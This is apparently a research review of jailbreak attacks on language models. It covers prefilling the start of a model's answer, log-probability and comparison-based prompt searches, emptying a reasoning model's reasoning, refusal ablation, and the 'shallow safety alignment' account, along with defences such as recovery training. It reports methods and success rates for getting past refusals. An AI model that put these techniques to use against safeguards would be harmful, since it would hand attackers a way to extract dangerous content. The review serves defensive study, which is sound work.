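Newer closed models offer less access to log-probabilities and sampling controls. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user writes that log-probabilities have been missing from the company's reasoning models since o1-preview. Another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an API error indicating that the GPT-5 series doesn't support them either, although users still got some log-probabilities from GPT-5.1. Microsoft, which also hosts OpenAI's models, lists temperature, top-p, log-probabilities and logit bias as unsupported with reasoning models. However, GPT-5.2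 and GPT-5.4 accept the first three when the customer turns reasoning off.

Anthropic has cut back its sampling controls too. Under its migration guide, customers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 may set temperature or top-p, but not both. OpenRouter (2026), a service that routes requests to many companies' models, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores temperature, top-p and top-k. On such a model, this tier gives an attacker little more than chat does. Anyone who runs an open-weight model still has all these outputs and settings.

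### How much the extra signal adds

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, ran three attacks on seven open models. The first, PAIR, needs only chat access and uses another language model to rewrite the prompt based on the target's replies. The second is Andriushchenko and colleagues' log-probability attack. The third, AutoDAN, generates new prompts from the best earlier ones.

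| Model | PAIR (chat) | Log-probability attack | AutoDAN ("white-box") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 4% | 2% | 16% |
| Llama-2-13B | 0% | 14% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 88% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4% | 90% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8% | 92% | 86% |
| Mistral-7B | 16% | 98% | 8% |
| Vicuna-7B | 36% | 96% | 82% |

The log-probability attack averaged 69%, compared with 10% for PAIR. Some of that gap comes from the log-probability attack's hand-written template, which doesn't use log-probabilities. The table also can't show what gradients would add, because AutoDAN is labeled white-box but doesn't use them.

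An attack's implementation can matter more than the signal it uses. On Llama-2-7B, Park and colleagues measured a 2% success rate for an attack whose inventors had reported 100% on the same 50 requests. When they added an unrelated personality description to the system prompt, the success rate of the same attack strings rose to 58%.

*Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) makes a closer comparison between two searches that both used Andriushchenko and colleagues' templates. One used log-probabilities. The other asked the target model which of two prompts was more likely to get a certain kind of answer, and kept that prompt. Models were poor at rating a single input on a numerical scale but fairly reliable at comparing two.

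| Model | No search | Log-probability search | Text-only search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 54% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 28% | 56% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% | Unavailable | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | Unavailable | 40% |

On the first three models, log-probabilities made no measurable difference, although the 100% ceiling would hide any difference in strength. On GPT-4.1 mini, the search that used them did 42 percentage points worse than the text-only search. Zhang and colleagues suggest that pushing directly for an agreeable opening triggered the model's defences. An attacker with log-probabilities could also run the text-only search, so the worst-case attack success rate at that access tier is at least 98%.

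Log-probabilities helped much more when Zhang and colleagues altered images to make models misidentify them. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the search succeeded 96.5% of the time with log-probabilities and 21.0% without. The results show that text comparisons can be a poor substitute for a precise score, although these attacks don't test refusals.

A developer may also be able to train a model to refuse these comparisons. GPT-4o mini consistently refused to make them in the jailbreak tests, so the text-only search had no feedback to guide it.

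## Prefilling the start of the model's answer

A log-probability search can take thousands of queries to find a prompt that makes the model likely to start its answer by agreeing. With prefilling, the attacker skips the search and writes that opening directly into the model's answer, and the model continues from it.

In ordinary sampling, each new token y_t depends on the request x and on the tokens already in the answer:

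y_t ~ P(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1}).

In a prefill attack, the attacker fixes the first k tokens, ŷ_1 to ŷ_k, and the software starts sampling at the next one:

y_{k+1} ~ P(y_{k+1} | x, ŷ_1, …, ŷ_k).

The rest of the answer follows in the usual way. The request and the weights stay the same.

The effect on refusal training is easiest to see by splitting a probability in two:

P(prefix, then harmful text | x) = P(prefix | x) × P(harmful text | x, prefix).

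Refusal training makes the first factor tiny. If it is one in a million and the second factor is 80%, someone who sends the request through chat would get this kind of answer less than once in a million tries. Prefilling sets the first factor to 1, so the same person would get it 80% of the time. A prefilling test therefore measures the second factor, which stays high unless refusal training also affects more than the first few tokens of an answer.

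Telling the model in a message to begin its answer a certain way is much weaker, because the model can still refuse.

### Who can prefill

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can prefill its answers, since they control all the text that goes into it. This takes only a few lines of code and requires no gradients or changes to the weights. *Sockpuppetting* (Dotsinski and Eustratiadis, 2026) reports that some companies that host models also offer prefilling through their APIs.

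Prefilling also has ordinary uses. In 2025, Anthropic recommended it to developers for skipping introductory text, forcing a format such as JSON, or keeping a character consistent in role-play. Prefilling did not work with extended thinking, the mode in which Claude reasons before it answers.

### The attacks on Claude

Vega and colleagues first showed in 2023 that simple prefixes worked on early open-weight models, according to *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026). The following year, Andriushchenko and colleagues used prefilling on Claude, a closed model. They reached 100% success rates by combining a prefix with a hand-written prompt template and up to 100 tries per request. Separate tests of these parts give a better idea of what the prefix added.

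| Model | Template, one try | Template and prefix, one try | Template and prefix, ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.0 | 92% | 92% | 100% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | 14% | 64% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% | 96% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 2% | 98% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0% | 76% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48% | 100% | 100% |

The prefix made no difference on Claude 2.0, because the template already worked on nearly every request. On the three Claude 3 models, the prefix accounted for almost all of the attack's success. For each model, the first two columns use the same requests, judge and number of tries, so comparing them gives an unusually clean measurement of how much one extra permission helps an attacker.

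The template still helped. With the prefix but no template, one try succeeded on 16% to 64% of requests, depending on the model.

The result for Claude 2.1 is less reliable. The attack took 100 tries to reach 100% success, and Andriushchenko and colleagues found that GPT-4, the judge, had given the top score to several useless answers. Some only copied the template's headings without filling in any instructions.

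### Fifty open-weight models

Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI tested prefilling on 50 open-weight models from six developers. They used 179 requests from ClearHarm, a set of unambiguously harmful requests that mostly concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They tried each request with 115 prefixes, five versions for each of 23 strategies. An uncensored model wrote most of the prefixes.

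Two judge models assessed every answer. GPT-OSS-Safeguard rated how much the answer would help someone do harm, and a rating of at least 80% of the maximum counted as a success. Qwen3Guard only labelled the answer harmful or not. The main results count a success only when the answer reached the 80% threshold and Qwen3Guard labelled it harmful. Neither judge was given the prefix, so the attacker's own words could not count as harmful output.

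The paper has two measures of success. The first describes an attacker who picks one strategy and tries its five versions:

ASR_best = the highest value, among the 23 strategies, of (requests with a success in that strategy's five versions) / 179.

The second describes an attacker who tries everything:

ASR_any = (requests with a success in any of the 115 answers) / 179.

Repeating a request can succeed without any attack, so Struppek and colleagues also sent each plain request 115 times. They divided the answers into 23 groups of five and used the group with the most successes as the baseline for ASR_best. This slightly inflates the baseline, since it picks the luckiest group.

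| Model | Plain, five tries | Plain, 115 tries | Prefilled, best strategy | Prefilled, all strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (0528) | 53.6% | 83.2% | 96.1% | 99.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 67.0% | 93.3% | 93.3% | 98.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B Instruct | 23.5% | 67.0% | 91.1% | 97.2% |
| GLM-4.7 | 15.6% | 16.2% | 73.7% | 96.1% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 7.8% | 8.9% | 91.6% | 100% |
| Qwen3-2507 235B Instruct | 0.6% | 0.6% | 87.7% | 96.6% |
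| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 5.6% | 7.3% | 87.2% | 97.2% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 0.6% | 0.6% | 32.4% | 75.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prefix in the reasoning | 0.6% | 0.6% | 17.3% | 25.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, reasoning left empty | 14.5% | 29.6% | 90.5% | 100% |

Compared with repeating a plain request, prefilling added much more for some models than for others. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 98.3% of requests with prefilling, but also to 93.3% when simply asked 115 times, so the attack added little except speed. Qwen3-2507 235B Instruct gave a harmful answer to only one of the 179 requests when asked plainly 115 times each, but to 173 with prefilling. A tester limited to plain requests would have rated it among the safest models in the study.

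The same baseline also tests whether the judges mistake refusals for harmful answers. It included more than 20,000 answers, presumably nearly all refusals, and the two judges together flagged answers to only one request. Such mistakes therefore can't explain the high rates under prefilling. The judges may still have overrated answers that complied but were wrong, because Struppek and colleagues did not check whether the harmful instructions were accurate.

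Results were similar on StrongREJECT's 313 requests, which cover a wider range of harms. For the six models the paper features most, trying all the strategies succeeded on 80% to 97% of those requests, with GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning left empty.

### Size and the choice of prefix

In the Llama 3.1 Instruct family, larger models were barely more robust to prefilling. Trying all the strategies succeeded on 98.3% of requests at 8 billion weights, 98.3% at 70 billion and 97.2% at 405 billion. Size seemed to help more against plain requests, where the success rate with five tries fell from 67.0% to 36.3% to 23.5%.

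In the Qwen3-2507 Thinking family, prefilling succeeded more often against the larger models. Its success rate rose from 69.8% for the version with 4 billion weights to 84.4% for the one with 235 billion. Struppek and colleagues suggest this may be because only part of the network in these models handles each token, but that is a guess, since the family has only three models.

The wording of the prefix mattered far more than model size. Across six recent models, a generic phrase of agreement succeeded on 19.6% of requests on average. A phrase agreeing to the specific request succeeded on 47.1%, and the best strategy succeeded on 73.7%. Prefixes that scrambled the text, such as by reversing words, did badly. No strategy was best on every model.

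Testing a defence with only one stock prefix can overstate its robustness. A developer could train a model to recover from that prefix and measure a large improvement, even though the model still fails against a different one. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis found that a trivial formatting change raised the success rate of a standard prefix on Qwen3-8B from 61% to 98%. They advise researchers to test defences against a range of prefixes.

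### Reasoning models

An attacker who runs a reasoning model can put the prefix in its reasoning or in its final answer.

Struppek and colleagues mainly put the prefill at the start of the model's reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7, Kimi-K2-Thinking and the Qwen3 models then wrote most of the harmful material in their reasoning and often refused in the final answer. The researchers counted these cases as successful attacks. When they read some of the successful outputs, they found well-organised text rather than loose notes, often with step-by-step instructions or working code.

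This way of counting is right for an attacker running the model locally, who can still read the reasoning if the model refuses at the end. It would be wrong for a product that shows customers only the final answer, because they would see a refusal. The attack would also be impossible on such a product unless it let customers write into the hidden reasoning.

The choice makes a large difference even without prefilling. DeepSeek-R1 gave harmful output for 83.2% of plain requests in 115 tries when it reasoned first, but for 14.0% when the researchers made it skip the reasoning. Much of the harmful text in the first test was probably in the reasoning, although skipping it may also change how the model answers. These rates aren't comparable with those from studies that judge only final answers.

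By contrast, GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, usually responded to a prefix in its reasoning by briefly explaining why the request was not allowed, then refusing. All 115 prefixes together succeeded on only 25.1% of requests. But when the researchers left the reasoning stage empty and put the prefix in the final answer, the attack succeeded on every request, and on 99.4% of requests to the smaller GPT-OSS-20B.

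Part of that jump came from emptying the model's reasoning rather than from the prefix. With empty reasoning and no prefix, plain requests to GPT-OSS-120B succeeded in 29.6% of 115 tries, up from 0.6% with normal reasoning. The model's refusals evidently depended a good deal on reasoning about the request first, and someone who runs the weights can remove that step. Removing it did not work on every model. Qwen3-2507 and Qwen3-Next mostly reasoned anyway, despite the signal that their reasoning was over.

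Even the 25.1% rate depended more on the prefixes than on the model. Struppek and colleagues looked at how GPT-OSS-120B normally reasons about borderline requests and wrote a prefix in the same style. When placed in the model's reasoning, this prefix succeeded on 92.2% of requests, compared with 17.3% for the best general strategy in the same position. They describe this as a quick effort with little tuning. A similar approach raised the rate on Qwen3-Next Thinking from 32.4% to 54.8%, and to 83.8% when they also cut the reasoning short after the prefix.

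### How much the judges disagreed

The apparent robustness of Qwen3-Next Thinking is also partly due to the rule that both judges must flag the same answer. The best strategy succeeded on 87.7% of requests according to GPT-OSS-Safeguard alone and 97.2% according to Qwen3Guard alone, but only 32.4% when both had to agree. The rule made much less difference for Qwen3-Next Instruct, where the corresponding figures were 88.8%, 99.4% and 87.2%.

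For GPT-OSS-120B with a prefix in the reasoning, the 25.1% becomes 40.2% with GPT-OSS-Safeguard as the only judge and 84.4% with Qwen3Guard alone. The 84.4% is hard to trust because, with no prefix, Qwen3Guard flagged answers to 46.9% of the plain requests to this model, while GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged 7.8%. Nearly all of Qwen3Guard's flags appeared within a single group of five tries, which suggests that the judges consistently disagree about certain requests rather than making random errors.

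Struppek and colleagues call the stricter rule a conservative lower bound, and a manual check found few errors in either direction. They conclude that newer models such as Qwen3-Next Thinking are more robust than earlier ones. That may be true, but this part of the evidence depends heavily on where the two judges' verdicts overlap.

### What prefilling does to the model's abilities

Struppek and colleagues tested whether prefilling makes a model worse at its task by adding prefixes to harmless questions from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA Diamond, a science benchmark.

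GPT-OSS-120B normally solved 96.2% of the mathematics problems. With its reasoning left empty, almost every prefix strategy lowered that score by 10 to 54 percentage points. Its science score fell by an average of 14.8 points. The two Qwen3-Next models, which kept reasoning, lost little or no accuracy with most strategies. The drop therefore seems to come mainly from losing the reasoning stage. The prefix tailored to GPT-OSS-120B left that stage in place and lowered its scores by only 4.8 points in mathematics and 4.1 in science.

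Struppek and colleagues argue that many harmful requests call for factual knowledge rather than reasoning, so an attacker may not mind losing the model's reasoning. Their own test set consists mostly of general requests for information, so it doesn't measure how well a prefilled model would handle a long technical problem, where an attacker would need reasoning most.

They also compared prefilling with refusal ablation, which removes the internal direction that carries refusal in a model. After ablation, Qwen3-Next Thinking gave harmful answers to 78.2% of requests, Qwen3-Next Instruct to 91.6% and GPT-OSS-120B to 98.3%. The paper describes these rates as roughly matching those for all prefix strategies combined, but the ablated models had five tries per request and the prefilled ones had 115. Ablation did better than the best single prefix strategy, which also had five tries, on all three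 models, and by a wide margin on Qwen3-Next Thinking.

Whether prefilling or ablation produced better answers depended on the model. GPT-5.2 compared the best prefilled answer to each request with the best answer from the ablated model. It rated the prefilled answer better 86.9% of the time for GPT-OSS-120B, but rated the ablated model's answer better 85.8% of the time for Qwen3-Next Instruct and 92.2% for Qwen3-Next Thinking. Prefilling did worse than ablation on the Qwen models even though it had far more answers to choose from.

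### Prefilling against gradient search

Dotsinski and Eustratiadis found that simple prefixes typed at the start of the answer beat GCG, a gradient search, on three small open-weight models, even though gradient search needs the weights, a good deal of computing and some expertise. They tried three prefixes on each of 100 harmful requests and counted a success if any of the three worked. They ran GCG separately on every request.

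The three prefixes succeeded on 22% of requests for Gemma-7B, 90% for Llama-3.1-8B and 99% for Qwen3-8B. GCG did about as well as no attack on the first two models and worse than the weakest prefix on all three. The whole prefilling experiment took about 7 hours on an A100, a high-end graphics processor, while GCG took about 64. Of the three models, Qwen3-8B refused plain requests most often but was the easiest to break with a prefix.

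The GCG success rates are suspiciously low, as Dotsinski and Eustratiadis acknowledge. Their implementation stopped early when it was making no progress, and other papers report success rates from 23.7% to 88% for GCG on Llama-2-7B. The experiment shows that prefilling takes little compute and often succeeds, but it doesn't show that access to gradients is less useful to an attacker than the ability to prefill.

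The word "sockpuppetting" in the paper's title refers to a combination of prefilling and gradient search, in which the search optimises a string of tokens at the start of the model's answer instead of at the end of the request. The researchers trained one string per model on 25 requests and tested it on 100 others. On Llama-3.1-8B, the best version beat ordinary gradient search by 64 percentage points. Most of that lead disappeared when they gave both searches the same target phrase, which suggests that the phrase mattered more than the position. The combined attack did better than simple prefixes only on Gemma-7B, with 31% against 22%. Training the strings for all three models took about 119 hours of computing.

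Gemma-7B may resist prefilling because it often continues from the agreeable opening and then refuses, sometimes mid-answer. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis noticed this behavior in all three models, most often in Gemma and least often in Qwen, but this was their impression from reading outputs and they did not measure it.

However, Gemma-7B is not robust in general. The log-probability search of Andriushchenko and colleagues reached a 100% attack success rate on the same model, using different requests, a different judge and thousands of queries. Testing only a few prefixes would have missed that weakness, even though prefilling is usually the stronger attack.

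### Anthropic's removal of prefilling

Anthropic's newer models no longer support the feature that made the 2024 attacks on Claude possible. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, starting with the Claude 4.6 models and Claude Mythos Preview, the API rejects any request that ends with a partly written answer for Claude to continue. Developers can still include model messages earlier in a conversation. Older models still accept prefixes, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which remains on the company's list of current models.

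The guide's stated reason is that newer models follow instructions well enough to make most uses of prefilling unnecessary. For developers who used it to set the format of answers, Anthropic recommends a separate feature that forces answers into a given structure. The guide also lists getting around unnecessary refusals as a past use of prefilling, and says that Claude is now much better at refusing only when it should.

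Dotsinski and Eustratiadis recommend that providers of closed models restrict or clean up what customers write in the model's part of the conversation. A provider can do this without retraining the model, but the restriction also limits outside testers, who can no longer use the public API to measure how a new Claude model would respond if an attacker wrote the first words of its answer.

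## How many tokens deep refusal training goes

Prefilling works when refusal training makes a model unlikely to start a harmful answer but does little to stop it from continuing one. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, proposed that refusal training usually has this weakness. Their hypothesis, called shallow safety alignment, is that the training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer, and that the model then behaves much like the base model, which is the model before chat and refusal training.

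Refusals tend to open in the same few ways. On HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful requests, 96.1% of Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and 96.7% of Gemma-7B-1.1-IT's began with "I am unable".

### Measuring the change at each token

Qi and colleagues compared the trained and base models at each position in an answer using KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. At position k,

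KL_k = Σ_v P_trained(v | x, y_<k) × ln[P_trained(v | x, y_<k) / P_base(v | x, y_<k)],

where x is the request, y_<k is the answer up to that point, and the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The result is zero if the two models give identical probabilities.

Here is an invented example with only two possible tokens, one that starts a refusal and one that carries on with a harmful answer.

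| Position in the harmful answer | Trained model (refuse / carry on) | Base model (refuse / carry on) | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% / 2% | 10% / 90% | 2.16 |
| 20 | 5% / 95% | 2% / 98% | 0.016 |

At the twentieth token, the training more than doubles the chance of a refusal, but only to 5%. The KL divergence there is about 130 times smaller than at the first token.

Qi and colleagues compared the probabilities that the base and refusal-trained versions of a model assign at each token of a harmful answer. The trained models would not normally write such answers, so the researchers took them from a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the KL divergence between the two versions was much higher over the first few tokens than later on.

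The curve doesn't isolate the effect of refusal training, because the trained models had also learned to act as chat assistants. Qi and colleagues note that earlier research found a similar decline over the course of an answer outside safety settings. The curve's shape may therefore be partly due to chat training in general.

A companion test covered only the base models. With no refusal phrase added, Llama-2-7B answered 68.6% of the requests harmfully, and Gemma-7B 85.4%. When Qi and colleagues started each answer with one of five refusal phrases, the rates fell to between 2.1% and 16.4% for Llama and between 1.0% and 14.1% for Gemma, depending on the phrase. In ordinary text, people who start by refusing rarely go on to help, and the base models had already learned this pattern.

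A developer could therefore make a model look safe in chat tests just by teaching it to open with a refusal. The companion test shows that this is possible, and the KL curve is the evidence that it happens in real training.

### Why training might change so little after the opening

Qi and colleagues give two reasons why refusal training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. First, people who write example answers for training don't normally start a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. Second, reinforcement learning scores the model on answers it generates itself, so once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening that training could penalise.

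*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds a mathematical explanation. When training raises a token's probability p, the push on that token's raw score is proportional to 1 − p. A token at 10% gets a push of 0.9, but one at 99% gets only 0.01. After "I cannot", the base model can already predict much of the rest of a refusal, so training has little left to correct.

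Lyu and colleagues prove that training leaves later positions nearly unchanged if the base model is almost certain of each later token. In their measurements on two Llama models, the probability of each token rose sharply after the opening but settled at around 50%, which they consider high for open-ended text. However, their limit on the size of the later updates is proportional to √(2ε), where 1 − ε is the token's probability. At 50% this factor equals 1, so the limit no longer implies that the updates are small. The proof gives a plausible reason for the pattern but doesn't establish how strong the effect is in real models.

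*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also attributes the shallow depth of refusal training to weak training signals at later token positions. It adds that early tokens affect every later prediction, so the parts of the model that produce them receive corrections from the whole answer.

### One weakness at several access tiers

If refusal depends mostly on the opening of the response, then GCG, log-probability searches, repeated sampling and prefilling all work by getting the model past the few tokens where it would refuse. Prefilling five tokens of a harmful answer raised the attack success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat from near zero to 42.1%, and prefilling 40 raised it only to 57.0%.

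Fine-tuning can make the model produce a harmful opening without help from the prompt. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the largest changes were at the first few tokens. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six updates.

Training on harmless data had a similar but smaller effect. The attack success rate was 22.1% after ten updates on a dataset of dialogue summaries, and only 25.5% after more than 600. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to start helpful answers with a stock pleasantry, which the summaries lacked. Training the model to drop that opening may also have disrupted its refusals.

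### Training a model to recover

Qi and colleagues tried to make refusal deeper by training Llama-2-7B-Chat to recover from a harmful start. Each training example consisted of a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. They showed the model the first k tokens of h and trained it to continue with r. The objective was to minimise

α × E[−log P(r | x, h_≤k)] + (1 − α) × E[−log P(y′ | x′)],

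where E is an average over the training data. The second term trains the model to keep giving its original answers y′ to harmless requests x′. Half the time k was zero, which is ordinary refusal training, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. They used 256 harmful examples and set α to 0.2.

| Attack | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
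| GCG, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, requests from the original GCG paper | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The KL divergence at later tokens also rose. The GCG result is the most interesting, because the training included no GCG prompts and the researchers optimised new ones against the retrained model. Training a model to recover from a bad start to its answer evidently gave some protection against an attack through the prompt. The model's win rate against an older OpenAI model on a test of general helpfulness fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%.

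Recovery training looks less attractive in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026), which used it as a baseline on five models. After the training, Llama3-8B answered only 26% of harmless questions that sounded dangerous, down from 98%. Gemma2-9B still answered all of them, but the average success rate of six prompt attacks against it fell only from 47.5% to 39.6%.

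### Longer prefixes and harmful text inside a refusal

Qi and colleagues tested prefixes of up to 40 tokens, well within the 100 used in training. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested longer prefixes in *Any-Depth Alignment* and found that recovery-trained models refused only about 40% of the time after 500 tokens of a harmful answer. This was still far better than the original models, whose refusal rates fell to almost zero. Claude Sonnet 4, which had looked relatively robust to prefilling, refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens.

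These figures may understate safety somewhat. The researchers searched for refusal phrases in the next 50 tokens, so they would have missed a later refusal or a harmless change of subject.

Recovery can also be easy to undo. After 50 updates on ordinary instruction data, a recovery-trained Gemma-2-9B's refusal rate with a 100-token prefix fell from 90% to 10%. Qi and colleagues had earlier tested Llama-2-7B on plain requests, without a prefix, and found that recovery training helped preserve refusals. After fine-tuning on dialogue summaries, their recovery-trained model had an attack success rate of 2.1%, compared with 23.4% for the original. The results may differ because harmless fine-tuning removes the ability to recover but leaves the opening refusal intact, although the two studies also used different models and data.

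Lyu and colleagues found another gap by inserting harmful text partway through a refusal. This requires the same access as prefilling, since the attacker writes part of the model's answer. They tested three versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat, inserting 25 to 100 tokens of harmful text.

| Extra training | ASR, harmful text at the start (25 to 100 tokens) | ASR, harmful text inside a refusal (25 to 100 tokens) |
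|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3% to 84.3% | 76.6% to 85.8% |
| Recovery from a harmful start | 3.8% to 20.9% | 18.4% to 34.3% |
| Recovery from harmful text inside a refusal | 6.5% to 21.2% | 2.7% to 5.9% |

The last version inserted harmful text at 32 random points in each refusal and trained on the point where the model was most likely to continue it. It did about as well as ordinary recovery training when the harmful text came at the start of the response, and much better when it came later.

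The first row counts against the simplest version of the shallow-alignment hypothesis. If only the first few tokens mattered, a model that had already begun with a refusal should have been fairly safe, but the attack worked just as well in that case. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the deeper problem is a model's tendency to continue whatever text came just before.

Better preference training may also add depth. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a staged training method with DPO, a standard method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The staged method suppressed unsafe text more strongly between tokens 20 and 100, with an average score of 9.0 against DPO's 3.3, and its models resisted prefilling better. Suppression also increased at the opening tokens, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improved resistance came from depth.

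*ShallowDefend* trains the model to assess the user's intent before it decides. The KL divergence between the trained and untrained models then spreads across the assessment and peaks near the decision rather than at the first token. After the decision, the two models converge again, so it is unclear how the trained model would behave if an attacker wrote both the assessment and the decision.

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues use shallow refusal instead of trying to deepen it. During a long answer, their software periodically inserts the marker that normally opens the model's turn. This returns the model to the position where refusal is strongest, and if it starts to refuse, the software stops the answer. The method raised Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate above 95%, even after 500 harmful tokens. It needs no retraining, but like a filter, it works only when a provider runs the model.

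### Limiting how far fine-tuning can move the opening

Qi and colleagues also designed a fine-tuning method that holds the first five tokens close to the original model. For each training answer y, it minimises

−Σ_t (2/β_t) log σ(β_t log r_t),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and r_t is the new model's probability for token y_t divided by the original model's. The effect is easier to see in the weight that each token gets during training, relative to ordinary fine-tuning:

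w_t = 2 / (1 + r_t^β_t).

Every token starts with a weight of 1. If fine-tuning has made a token ten times more likely, its weight drops to about 0.02 with β = 2, so training almost stops pushing it further, but only to 0.89 with β = 0.1. Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest.

After fine-tuning on harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat had an attack success rate of 4.6% with this method and 88.9% with ordinary fine-tuning. The model could still learn harmless tasks, though its accuracy on school mathematics was 37.4%, compared with 41.7% with ordinary fine-tuning.

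Comparing different β values gives good evidence that the opening tokens matter. With the weak constraint on every token, the attack success rate was 86.2%, so tightening it on only the first five tokens produced nearly all of the reduction. Applying the strong constraint to every token lowered the rate further, to 0.5%, but mathematics accuracy fell to 2.1%.

However, the method depended on starting training with ten gentle warm-up updates. Without them, the 4.6% rate rose to 29.1%. For an attack that trained the model to be completely obedient, the rate rose from 8.1% to 69.6%.

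A provider could impose such a constraint on customers who fine-tune through its API, but someone with the weights can use ordinary fine-tuning instead. *No, of Course I Can!* (2025) showed that some fine-tuning attacks don't depend on the opening tokens.

### Models that refuse later

Reasoning models are a harder test for the hypothesis, because they can write a lot before they refuse. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) studied four open-weight reasoning models. It generated five reasoning traces for each of 1,946 requests, then five answers from each trace. Answers from the same trace were much more consistent than answers to the same request overall, so whether the model refused often depended on what it had written while reasoning.

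The researchers then looked at requests where the reasoning made the most difference. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the first sentence of the reasoning often determined the outcome. In one case, two opening sentences with almost the same meaning led to average StrongREJECT scores of 0.00 and 0.98. For GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome became clear more gradually. This may be because OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B to reason about safety rules, while the DeepSeek model has no documented safety training of its own.

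*First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that two such DeepSeek models began the vast majority of their responses with an agreeable word like "Okay", even when they went on to refuse. The first token was a poor predictor of whether they would refuse, but forcing a single safety-related token at the start of the reasoning still cut the rate of harmful answers from 49.2% to 20.1% on the 7B model and from 37.4% to 4.5% on the 8B model. Longer safety phrases did not consistently lower the rate further.

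### What happens inside the network

Counting tokens shows where the output changes, but not how the network produces a refusal or why it fails to. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues trained a simple classifier on models' internal activity at the inserted turn marker. The classifier recognised harmful answers almost perfectly, even 2,500 tokens in, while the models kept writing them. The network still contained information about the harm, but that information wasn't leading to a refusal.

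Studies of reasoning models differ on where the refusal signal drops. Yang and colleagues saw it drop at the first token of the reasoning. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found that in many poorly aligned models it stayed strong throughout the reasoning and dropped just before the final answer. The two studies used different measurements, so their findings may not conflict.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) describes another kind of shallowness. In some model families, refusal depended on a small internal feature that tracks harm and made little use of the model's broader representation of right and wrong. Refusal could be shallow in this sense even if training had changed every token of the answer.

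Coalson and Hong tried to make refusal less dependent on any one internal feature. In most of the models they studied, removing a single direction in the network's activity was enough to disable refusal. They call such models fail-open, because losing one part of the safeguard makes them comply. Their alternative, fail-closed alignment, builds in backups through repeated rounds of training:

1. Find a direction whose removal stops the model from refusing.
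2. Remove that direction, along with all those found in earlier rounds.
3. Train the model to refuse without them, while keeping its answers to harmless requests close to the original.

After up to ten rounds, the average success rate of six prompt attacks across five models was 1.6%. The method was not built to counter prefilling, and its results against that attack varied much more between models. With prefixes of 5 to 25 tokens, the average attack success rate fell from 49.6% to 21.7%. The remaining rate was at most 5.5% for Gemma2-2B, Gemma2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B, but between 83.5% and 87.5% for Llama3-8B, which accounts for about 17 of the 21.7 points.

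Yet Llama3-8B was the most robust of the five retrained models against prompt attacks, which succeeded 0.5% of the time on average. It also kept refusing 99% of harmful requests when Coalson and Hong removed all ten directions found during training. Its refusals therefore didn't depend on those directions alone, but a five-token prefix still overcame them. Coalson and Hong suggest that some models may also need explicit training against prefilling.

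## Tools, retrieval, long context and visible reasoning

Developers mostly train and test refusals on chats in which a person types a harmful request and the model replies in ordinary text. An API lets the model read and write much more, including calls to outside software, uploaded documents, invented conversation histories and its own reasoning. Refusal training may cover any of these less thoroughly, so a good score in chat may not carry over to them. *SoK* lists function calls, context length and step-by-step reasoning as separate weak points, although its experiments used only single prompts.

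### Function calling

Function calling lets a model operate other software. The developer describes each function and its inputs, called arguments. To use a function, the model writes a structured call with the arguments filled in. The developer's program runs the function and returns the result, and the model then writes its reply. A refusal in that reply can't prevent harm that the call has already caused.

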